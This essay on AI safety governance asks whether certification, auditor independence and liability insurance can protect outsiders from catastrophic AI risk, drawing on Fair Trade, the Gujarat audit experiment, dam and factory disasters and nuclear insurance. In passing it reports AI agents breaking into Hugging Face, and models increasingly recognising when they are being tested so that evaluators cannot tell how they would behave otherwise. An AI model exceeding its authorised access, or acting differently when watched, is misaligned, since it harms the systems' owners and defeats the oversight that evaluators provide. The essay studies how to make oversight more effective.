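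A coffee drinker can easily picture the farmer who benefits from certification, but the person an AI safeguard saves would otherwise have died in a disaster that did not happen, and neither that person nor the customer will ever know it. Hainmueller and colleagues call the conditions under which a good is made a "credence" attribute, because a buyer cannot check them even after using the product. Coffee certifiers solve this by sending someone to inspect the farm and its contracts. An auditor can also inspect an AI developer's procedures, but nobody can easily observe how much those procedures reduce the risk. If a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, the chance of a year with no disaster rises only from 99.8% to 99.9%, so such a year is very weak evidence that the safeguard works.

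The biggest difference is that each purchase of Fair Trade coffee sent farmers a little more money, whatever other shoppers did. At the time of the experiment, Fair Trade paid farmers 20 cents a pound above the market price, so a scheme with 3% of the market could still do some good for the farmers who supplied it. A developer cannot make its model safer only for the customers who ask. Suppose it has a million customers and 3% of them care enough to pay for the $150 million shortfall. Each of those 30,000 would have to pay $5,000 a year, or $10,000 if half of them dropped out.

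Many of the customers are also companies, whose purchasing staff spend someone else's money. Protest can move companies, as it did Home Depot, and campaigners could try the same with a bank that uses an AI model. But they would find it harder to show the bank's customers a small chance of a future catastrophe than to show shoppers the old-growth wood in a Home Depot aisle.

### What AI buyers ask certifiers to check

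Companies that buy AI already ask for certificates, and the contents of those certificates are better evidence of what these companies want than any survey.

The best-known AI certification standard is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. CEPA, a think tank, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among its holders, so several frontier developers have it. Anthropic (2025) described its own certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks.

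An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that a company has a process for managing AI. As CEPA points out, it doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. It does give nervous corporate customers evidence that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages AI. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A developer could therefore follow its process properly, conclude that some risk to outsiders was acceptable, and keep the certificate.

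The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for the AI agents it certifies, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) explains that the standard deals with whether a particular agent is operating responsibly, while ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how a whole organisation governs AI. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1. The auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate (Schellman, 2026). A certificate lasts twelve months but lapses unless the agent is retested at least every three months (CompliancePoint, *What is AIUC-1*).

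LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* sets out the January 2026 version, which has 49 requirements, or "controls", in six groups.

| Group | Controls | Main harms addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 15 | Failures that nobody notices or owns, and breaches of regulations |
| Safety | 12 | Harmful or off-topic outputs that hurt customers or the firm's reputation |
| Security | 9 | Break-ins, data breaches and malicious use of the system |
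| Data and privacy | 7 | Leaks and misuse of users' and companies' data |
| Reliability | 4 | False answers and unauthorised actions that harm customers |
| Society | 2 | Cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse |

Some of the other controls would help outsiders too, especially those that stop an agent from exceeding its permissions. But only the last two are mainly about protecting society at large. One covers guardrails against using the system for cyberattacks, and the other guardrails against catastrophic misuse.

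Optimists can fairly point out that these two controls exist. Business customers wanted a certificate for AI agents that do not leak their data, and the certificate they got also covers biological weapons. Euro NCAP used the same kind of bundling to make car-makers take pedestrian safety seriously.

The two society controls are weaker, though. Five of the controls on safety and reliability require outside experts to test the agent at least every three months for faults such as false answers and unauthorised actions, but neither society control requires such testing. AIUC does some of it anyway. Its *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) lists societal impact among the subjects of more than 5,000 simulated attacks on one company's voice agents. It is also unclear how much the society controls require. LatticeFlow AI's version requires a firm to implement and document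 its guardrails, but CompliancePoint's summary has "implement or document", which a firm could satisfy with paperwork alone.

The certificate is also poorly suited to protecting outsiders, because it covers an agent that a business has put to work, and none of the 49 controls requires a frontier developer to contain a new model during training. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which of its products to put forward. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, and Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, are among the companies that have announced certificates. Neither is a frontier developer, and software for auditors is unlikely to lead to a pandemic.

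The people who promote AIUC-1 openly present it as a way to satisfy business customers. Sigman recommends it to organisations under pressure from customers or procurement teams. Fieldguide told its customers that its agents now met the bar set by "enterprise security, legal, and procurement teams". AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, said the certificate addressed the risks that keep companies from using agents widely, and named hallucinations, unauthorised actions, data leakage and security vulnerabilities. These are mainly problems for the company using the agent. It is reasonable for AIUC to sell what its customers want to buy.

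### What buyers can get into a contract

Contract terms are another indication of how much bargaining power customers have. Under leading developers' standard business terms, a customer can usually recover no more than it paid in the previous twelve months. If a shop pays $60,000 a year for a model and a fault in the model costs it $5 million, the shop can claim $60,000. It must bear the other $4.94 million itself unless it has insurance or has negotiated better terms.

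If customers cannot get a developer to cover their own losses, they are unlikely to get it to spend heavily on protecting strangers. The evidence is only suggestive, because software companies have long used similar caps, some customers may prefer a lower price to better cover, and large customers can negotiate. Tomei and colleagues report that AI suppliers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales, which suggests that buyers have power when enough of them hesitate. But the indemnities that developers advertise mostly cover copyright claims, where the customer itself might be sued for using the product, so here too buyers used their power to protect themselves.

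Outsiders never agreed to the cap, so it does not bind them. They can still sue the developer for whatever the law allows. Fear of such lawsuits may be one reason for what the developer does without being asked.

### Safeguards that customers did not ask for

Developers already pay for safeguards that few customers want, which is the best evidence against the sceptics. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers. By August 2024, METR had found that every policy it studied set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. As models approach those thresholds, the developers commit to protecting the models better against theft and to adding safeguards before customers can use them.

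These commitments cost developers sales. In September 2026, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Plenty of security firms would presumably have paid for those abilities. In its June 2026 system card, which reports safety tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A developer that cared only about pleasing customers would have less reason to look for such dangers, and even less to publish them.

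The simplest explanation is that many people at these companies believe AI could cause a catastrophe and do not want to be responsible for one. Staff who feel strongly about safety can also threaten to leave, and a developer that depends on a few skilled researchers has to take that threat seriously.

Fear of the law probably plays a part too. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company could face millions of dollars in fines if the accusation is correct, though OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. But the policies that METR studied in 2024 came before SB 53, so fear of that law cannot explain why developers wrote them. Developers may instead have hoped to prevent such laws, which is the "oppose and fend off" pathway that Auld and colleagues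 describe.

Some limits on new models came from the government rather than the developers. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* reports that in mid-2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with President Trump's directive barring foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI staggered a release while the government reviewed it, and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

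Anthropic's conduct is a better test of conviction because its founders worried about these dangers. Its safety policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Sceptics will say that Anthropic's conviction gave way once acting on it became expensive. Its defenders can reply that outsiders may be in more danger if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on. Both may be right, and on either view, what Anthropic does for outsiders now depends partly on what its rivals do. Anthropic kept its other safeguards, and both it and OpenAI paused some of their work later in 2026 after incidents involving their models. Conviction does seem to motivate a good deal of protection, but it is least dependable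 when protecting outsiders means falling behind rivals.

Certification would add little to safeguards that a developer adopts out of conviction. It could reassure outsiders that the developer was keeping its word, but the developer would adopt the safeguards anyway, and a rival without that conviction would have no new reason to seek certification.

### What investors stand to lose

Investors have a more selfish reason to care, and in theory a strong one, because a disaster that ruined the developer would wipe out their shares. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. For a company worth that much, cutting the yearly chance of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $1.4 billion a year to shareholders, more than nine times the $150 million shortfall in the earlier example. Shareholders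 should therefore want the developer to adopt the safeguard even if no customer will pay for it and they care nothing for outsiders.

This is a real weakness in the sceptics' simple model, which left out the company's value. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If the disaster would cost outsiders $50 trillion, the same cut in risk would be worth $50 billion a year to outsiders but still only $1.4 billion to shareholders. Shareholders would then have no reason to support a safeguard costing $5 billion.

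Delay is a particular problem. If a six-month pause let a competitor get ahead and cut the company's value by 1%, shareholders would lose $14 billion. They would accept that loss only if they expected the pause to reduce risk by a very large amount.

Investors also have to believe in the danger. Tomei and colleagues offer a formula for how an investor should value an uncertain return *X*:

*RAV* = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*)

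Here *RAV* is the risk-adjusted value, *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) measures how widely the possible returns vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes that variation. A higher risk of ruin lowers the expected return and usually increases the variation, so a cautious investor should pay less for a reckless developer. But *E*(*X*) is the investor's private return, which leaves out harm to other people unless someone makes the company pay for it. Tomei and colleagues warn that during periods of hype, investors may underestimate both the variation and their own dislike of it.

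OpenAI's fundraising gives little sign that investors were demanding more caution. In September it was seeking a higher valuation than its $852 billion in March, even though its agents had broken into Hugging Face in between. But the September figure was only an asking price. The break-in also did far less damage than a catastrophe would, so investors might react very differently to something worse.

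## Whether certifiers paid by developers will report danger to outsiders

A developer may seek a certificate that covers catastrophic risk because its staff believe in the danger or its investors insist. The certificate protects outsiders only if the auditor is willing to report what it finds, but the developer usually pays the auditor.

Business customers have some defence against a lenient auditor. If a certified AI agent deletes a shop's accounts, the shop learns that the certificate was worth little. It can warn other shops and stop paying extra for certified products, which makes the auditor's certificates less valuable to developers. People who might die in an epidemic that a model helped to start don't have this defence. They probably don't know that the certificate exists, and the epidemic might be the first public sign that it was wrong. Even if they found out earlier, they would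 have no purchase to withdraw.

### Why an auditor might please its client

In many industries, the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. A firm that dislikes the report can hire someone else next year. Even without a bribe, that prospect can lead an auditor to accept a doubtful explanation, leave an awkward question outside the scope of the audit, or describe a serious fault as an area for improvement.

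Auditors' concern for their reputation is a good reason to expect honest certificates when customers often find out about false ones, but a much weaker reason when the danger is a rare catastrophe. The usual argument for relying on reputation is that nobody will pay for a certificate from a firm known to sell them to anyone, so an auditor with many clients should refuse to lie for one of them.

An auditor's concern for its reputation can protect customers but fail to protect outsiders. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and would lose the account if it reported a serious fault. If the fault affects customers, they might have a 20% chance of discovering it within a year, and the scandal might cost the auditor $20 million in lost business. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of $4 million, so the auditor does better to report the fault. If the fault instead creates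 a 0.2% yearly chance of a catastrophe for outsiders that would also destroy the auditor's $100 million business, keeping quiet has an expected cost of only $200,000, a tenth of the fee. These figures are invented and leave out the auditor's conscience.

Reputation can even discourage auditors from reporting problems. Duflo and colleagues note that where firms shop for a favourable report, an auditor gains business by becoming known as lenient. A famous name doesn't guarantee rigour either. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed soon after its client Enron did. It had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that it ignored signs of fraud.

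Having clients pay their certifiers does less harm when the clients themselves would suffer from a hidden fault. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. Boiler owners paid for their own inspections, but they had good reason to want honest inspectors because a bad boiler could wreck their premises. AI developers have less reason to want honest inspectors when a danger would mostly harm other people.

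### The experiment in Gujarat

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when firms stop choosing and paying their own auditors. Factory pollution there harms people who may have no dealings with the factories. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

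An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The researchers inferred that auditors were often not taking all the readings they reported.

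The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A randomly chosen half of the plants came under a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
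- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of these plants to compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both arrangements.

Where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors' reports were badly wrong. The auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors also reported 73% of plants as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), but only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

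Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported higher pollution at the plants that were not paying them, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors joining. Some false reporting continued. 39% of the auditors' new particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

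Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. They argue that the parts support one another, since re-checks would achieve little if leniency still helped an auditor win clients, and higher pay would achieve little if nobody checked the work. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant, and that had not been enough.

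The regulator later adopted part of the package. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that 2015 guidelines required random assignment, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator acted on the recommendation to pay auditors a predetermined fee.

This is the best evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on who hires and pays it, but AI differs from Gujarat in two ways. The law required plants there to submit audits, and the regulator could punish them for what the audits showed. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once. A developer in a voluntary scheme could respond to a more honest auditor by leaving. AI audits would also be harder to re-check. A college can measure soot again ten days later, but nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe.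 An independent team could still re-check narrower claims, such as whether a model refuses to help make a biological weapon even when a skilled tester tries to get round its safeguards.

### Certificates before two disasters

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Many of them worked at the mine, and others were local residents or guests at an inn. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, an inspection company descended from the German boiler associations, had declared the dam stable twice in 2018.

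A safety factor compares a structure's strength with the load on it. TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a factor of 1.09 for the dam at Vale's mine against liquefaction, in which solid waste suddenly behaves like a liquid. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. In an email that later became public, one of the engineers worried that Vale would press them to sign off on the dam even if it did not pass.

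An expert panel that Vale's lawyers commissioned concluded that the dam failed through liquefaction. A judge in Minas Gerais held Vale responsible for repairing the damage. In 2022, Brazil's Comptroller General fined the company after concluding that it had submitted a positive stability declaration that should have been negative. State prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide in 2020, and alleged that Vale had rewarded consultants who cooperated and dropped those who did not. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also accused Vale of obtaining fraudulent stability certificates and misleading investors, but Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023, so no court ruled on the accusation.

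Brazilian law required the stability declaration. A legal requirement gave TÜV SÜD a client, but that client could still look for another auditor. (The mining industry later wrote a new standard for such dams.)

A fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers on 11 September 2012. Three weeks earlier, the Italian certification body RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. RINA based its decision on an inspection by a Pakistani subcontractor. Survivors described locked exits and barred windows.

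In 2020, a court in Karachi found that arsonists had started the fire and sentenced two men to death, but arson does not explain why so many people could not get out. Survivors and relatives sued KiK, a German retailer that was the factory's main customer. A court in Dortmund dismissed the claim in 2019 because it came too late under Pakistani law, without deciding whether KiK should have done more to protect the workers. RINA has denied responsibility.

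The workers at both sites had dealings with the firm that endangered them, so they were not strictly outsiders. But like outsiders, they could not choose or dismiss the certifier.

These cases show that a certifier can approve a site shortly before it kills hundreds of people. They do not show how often this happens, because a false certificate rarely attracts attention unless there is a disaster, and they do not prove that payment was the cause. The email about Brumadinho is strong evidence of client pressure, but the inspectors in Karachi may have just been careless, and careless inspectors could have missed the same faults even if a government had paid them. Gujarat is better evidence on payment because the researchers could compare the same auditors under two arrangements.

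### How much an AI auditor can see

Even an auditor with no financial interest in the result may miss a danger if the developer controls what the auditor can examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much trust an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice in AI and recommend it as a baseline for frontier systems. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and considers risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. AAL-3 would leave fewer assumptions untested, and AAL-4 would use continuous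 verification to rule out any important deception by the company.

For now, an honest auditor cannot promise that a developer has hidden nothing important. Brundage and colleagues found that even the best current assessments lack features standard in more established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information by independent auditors. Developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which would benefit from a larger market for audits, but they also know the present limits from experience.

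Independent testers often share a single connection to a model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They quickly reach its usage limit and cannot finish thorough tests before release. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are also getting better at recognising tests. When a model recognises a test, evaluators must guess how it would behave outside one.

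Even with more time, evaluators who test only the finished model could miss some dangers. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the danger behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore calls for evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

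### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in

Some of the best-known AI evaluators do not depend on fees from the companies they examine. METR is funded by donations, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its home page, *Featured Research*, states that it accepts no compensation for its assessments. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not pay METR for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

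Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards from inside the company. It has also discussed embedded evaluation with METR and other non-profits that would use their own money. Anthropic seems to accept the main objection to developers paying their own evaluators. CNBC quotes it as saying that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

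Because METR relies on donations, a developer can't cut off its income but can still deny it access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

METR's separate report on Anthropic in November suggests that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still publish unwelcome news. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive was calling for a slower pace and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged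 that the company had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and might show rivals how to go faster.

McCandlish may be right that publication would have increased the danger. But people outside Anthropic cannot tell whether a redaction protects them or the company, and METR cannot show them which without revealing what it agreed to withhold.

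OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access, as needed, to unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and researchers. This is much broader than the shared connections Axios described. Goodfire's work differs in purpose from an ordinary audit because its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

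A newsletter post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for working inside OpenAI. A team of six will spend four months there and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

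That last term is useful because it lets readers know when the company has blocked a finding. The post welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to speak to them. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with independent evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of them said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

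*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic who fears human extinction from AI, argues that evaluation has ended up helping AI companies. METR's November report is evidence against the view that evaluators only tell companies what they want to hear, but its redactions support the milder complaint that companies still have too much control over what the public learns.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

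Several proposals would have governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers against safety criteria. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still select and pay these bodies. Competition among verifiers rewards whatever their clients want, so it may not keep standards high and up to date, as supporters of IVOs expect. Auditors in Gujarat competed hard, and the price of an audit fell below the cost of doing it properly.

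The essay proposes compulsory insurance, which would put an insurer's capital behind the assessment. Other remedies keep the auditor but change who hires it. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom promotes IVOs, shares some of the worry raised in the essay. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who need revenue from large AI companies might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, they estimated that this contribution would be $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would move assessors to a different company after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

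If assessors were paid from a pooled fund, a single developer could no longer dismiss its assessor for an unfavourable report. However, the money would still come from developers, and all of them might prefer a lenient assessor. If their representatives controlled the fund, it could become much like one large client, so independent control of appointments is as important as pooling the money. A voluntary fund also could not make a careless developer contribute or admit assessors.

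Random assignment would reduce the fund's power to send a lenient assessor to a favoured company, but AI has far fewer auditors to choose from than Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the first year of the experiment. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and the four groups working with OpenAI have different specialities, so they cannot simply replace one another. Brundage and colleagues recommend some protections that would work even with few auditors, including standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for favourable terms, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers.

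A public body could instead appoint the auditor and pay it from taxes or a compulsory levy. The auditor would then not need to please the developer to win its next contract. But political pressure could replace commercial pressure, and public bodies can neglect their work too. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections were failing. The regulator then barely read the audits because it did not trust them. A publicly appointed auditor would protect outsiders only if someone with power over the developer acted on the auditor's reports.

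## The view that insurance can stand in for the missing customer

Supporters of insurance hope that insurers can act as the customer that outsiders lack. An auditor that misses a danger to outsiders risks losing some clients, but an insurer may have to pay the victims, so it has a selfish reason to prevent their injuries.

### From a lawsuit to an inspection

An insurer has a reason to care about harm to outsiders only if the law makes somebody pay for it. If the developer has to pay, the harm becomes one of its own costs instead of an externality. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on liability and insurance, argues that liability rises automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies, which often know best what is worth doing. The institute would let developers and their customers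 divide most losses by contract, but not losses from harm to outsiders, who have no say in the contract.

American law makes developers pay for only some of this harm. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that outsiders generally have to prove negligence, which means showing that the developer skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. A developer that ran the usual tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability, as they do to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. These people must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were.

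*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes strict liability for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a fixed cap, and the law would require it to carry insurance. Cristian Trout has since joined AIUC, which arranges insurance for AI agents, so he now has a stake in the idea.

Suppose a law like this is in force, and an insurer promises to pay up to $10 billion for a developer's accidents. If it thinks there is a 0.2% chance each year of paying the full amount, it expects to lose $20 million a year on average and has to charge more than that to stay in business. A safeguard that halves the chance saves the insurer $10 million a year on average. The insurer can pass on some of this saving by charging lower premiums to developers that adopt the safeguard. This is called risk-based pricing, where each client's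 premium depends on how dangerous its own conduct is. The insurer can also refuse to cover developers that don't adopt the safeguard.

The insurer needs to know that the safeguard is real. It can send its own engineers or ask for a certificate from an auditor it trusts. If it asks for a certificate, it becomes a customer for certification, and it loses money if the certificate is false.

The threat of refusing cover is powerful when companies can't do business without insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) gives the example of oil tankers. Nearly all major oil ports turn away ships that lack insurance for spills, collisions and injuries. In 2012, the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off this insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and most of the world's tankers stopped carrying Iranian oil.

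*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives older precedents. The fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build in brick. When electricity brought new fire hazards, insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to write standards and certify products. Insurers later set up an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

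Homeowners had their own reason to fear fire, though, and an insurer with many policies on the same street saved money whenever a fire did not spread to the neighbours. An AI catastrophe could harm people all over the world, most of whom have no policy with the developer's insurer.

AIUC is trying to connect safeguards, certificates and insurance for AI agents. Small AI companies buy insurance to win contracts with large ones, and they adopt safeguards to get the insurance. This gives them a reason to get certified, but the demand still starts with a business customer worried about its own losses. How much stricter the insurance makes AIUC as a certifier depends on how much of each claim AIUC would pay itself.

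The AI Frontiers essay on auditors proposed compulsory insurance, which would not depend on that customer. Developers might still choose and pay their insurers, as they do their auditors, but an insurer has more to lose. In the previous section's example, the lenient auditor took on an expected loss of $200,000 a year by ignoring a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. An insurer with $2 billion at stake that ignored the same danger would be covering an expected loss of $4 million a year without charging for it.

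An insurer can also sell more cover than it can pay out. If it has $100 million and sells $2 billion of cover, it has little reason to be careful, because a full claim would bankrupt it before it paid most of the money. Regulators therefore require insurers to hold reserves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would accept only insurers with a high financial-strength rating.

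Insurance also helps when a developer's executives don't believe in the danger. An executive who thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero will not worry much about a resulting lawsuit, but he has to pay the premium every year regardless. Trout considers overconfidence and the race for market share to be problems at least as serious in AI as developers' inability to pay damages.

### How much of the loss somebody must count

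The safeguard in the earlier example costs $200 million a year, earns $50 million from buyers and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. Even if a court would order the developer to pay for the whole disaster, a developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so the cut in risk is worth 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million a year, to its owners. Adding the $50 million from buyers gives $150 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer still turns it down.

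This developer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award, and so not deterred by losses beyond what it owns. Insurance can help by bringing in another company that has something to lose. If *L* is the most that the developer and its insurer would pay between them, the safeguard covers its $150 million shortfall only if

0.001 × *L* ≥ $150 million,

so *L* must be at least $150 billion. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial liability cover, even by combining several policies.

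| Most that the payer could lose | Yearly value of the cut in risk | Covers the $150 million shortfall? |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million (OpenAI's reported insurance) | $0.3 million | No |
| $2 billion (the minimum Trout suggests requiring) | $2 million | No |
| $20 billion (about the most a company can buy) | $20 million | No |
| $100 billion (the developer's own value) | $100 million | No |
| $120 billion (the developer plus $20 billion of cover) | $120 million | No |
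| $150 billion | $150 million | Just |
| $500 billion (the whole loss) | $500 million | Yes |

These figures hold only if victims are certain to win in court. If they had an even chance, every value in the middle column would halve.

The largest developers may be rich enough for liability to work without insurance. OpenAI is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, almost three times the loss in the example. But a valuation reflects the profits investors expect, and a company that had just caused a catastrophe might struggle to raise cash against it. In 2025, Trout thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive an unexpected $20 billion bill, but he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, then valued at about $300 billion and $60 billion. Both have grown a great deal since, but no developer could pay for the $50 trillion disaster considered earlier.

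Supporters might answer that an insurer can make the safeguard a condition of cover, but the developer could pay the insurer to drop that condition. If cover is compulsory and only one insurer sells it, the insurer can demand a $200 million safeguard at no cost to itself, and developers have to accept its terms or negotiate. With $2 billion at stake, the safeguard saves the insurer only $2 million a year, while it costs the developer a net $150 million, so both companies gain if the developer pays an extra $10 million in premiums to drop the condition. Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser would have made the same sort of deal, but here the outsiders, for whom the safeguard is worth $500 million, have no part in the bargain. A regulator could forbid such a deal, but would then have to decide for itself which safeguards are worth having.

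An insurer with a modest stake will insist mostly on cheap precautions. Some of these may be very good, and developers may have neglected them, but we can't expect insurance alone to bring about many of the expensive ones.

Insurance can also make developers less careful, a problem insurers call moral hazard. If a policy pays the first $20 billion of damage and the premium does not depend on the developer's conduct, the developer loses nothing from a $15 billion accident. According to Trout, Weil would reduce this problem by having insurance pay only after the developer has used up its own assets. The developer would then still risk losing everything it owned, and the insurer would have reason to worry about damage beyond that amount.

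### What nuclear insurers do

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. An accident could have cost far more than any operator owned, and insurers were unwilling to cover the whole risk. Private insurers could offer about $60 million of coverage for each plant, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which committed the government to pay up to $500 million more. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the Act as capping liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

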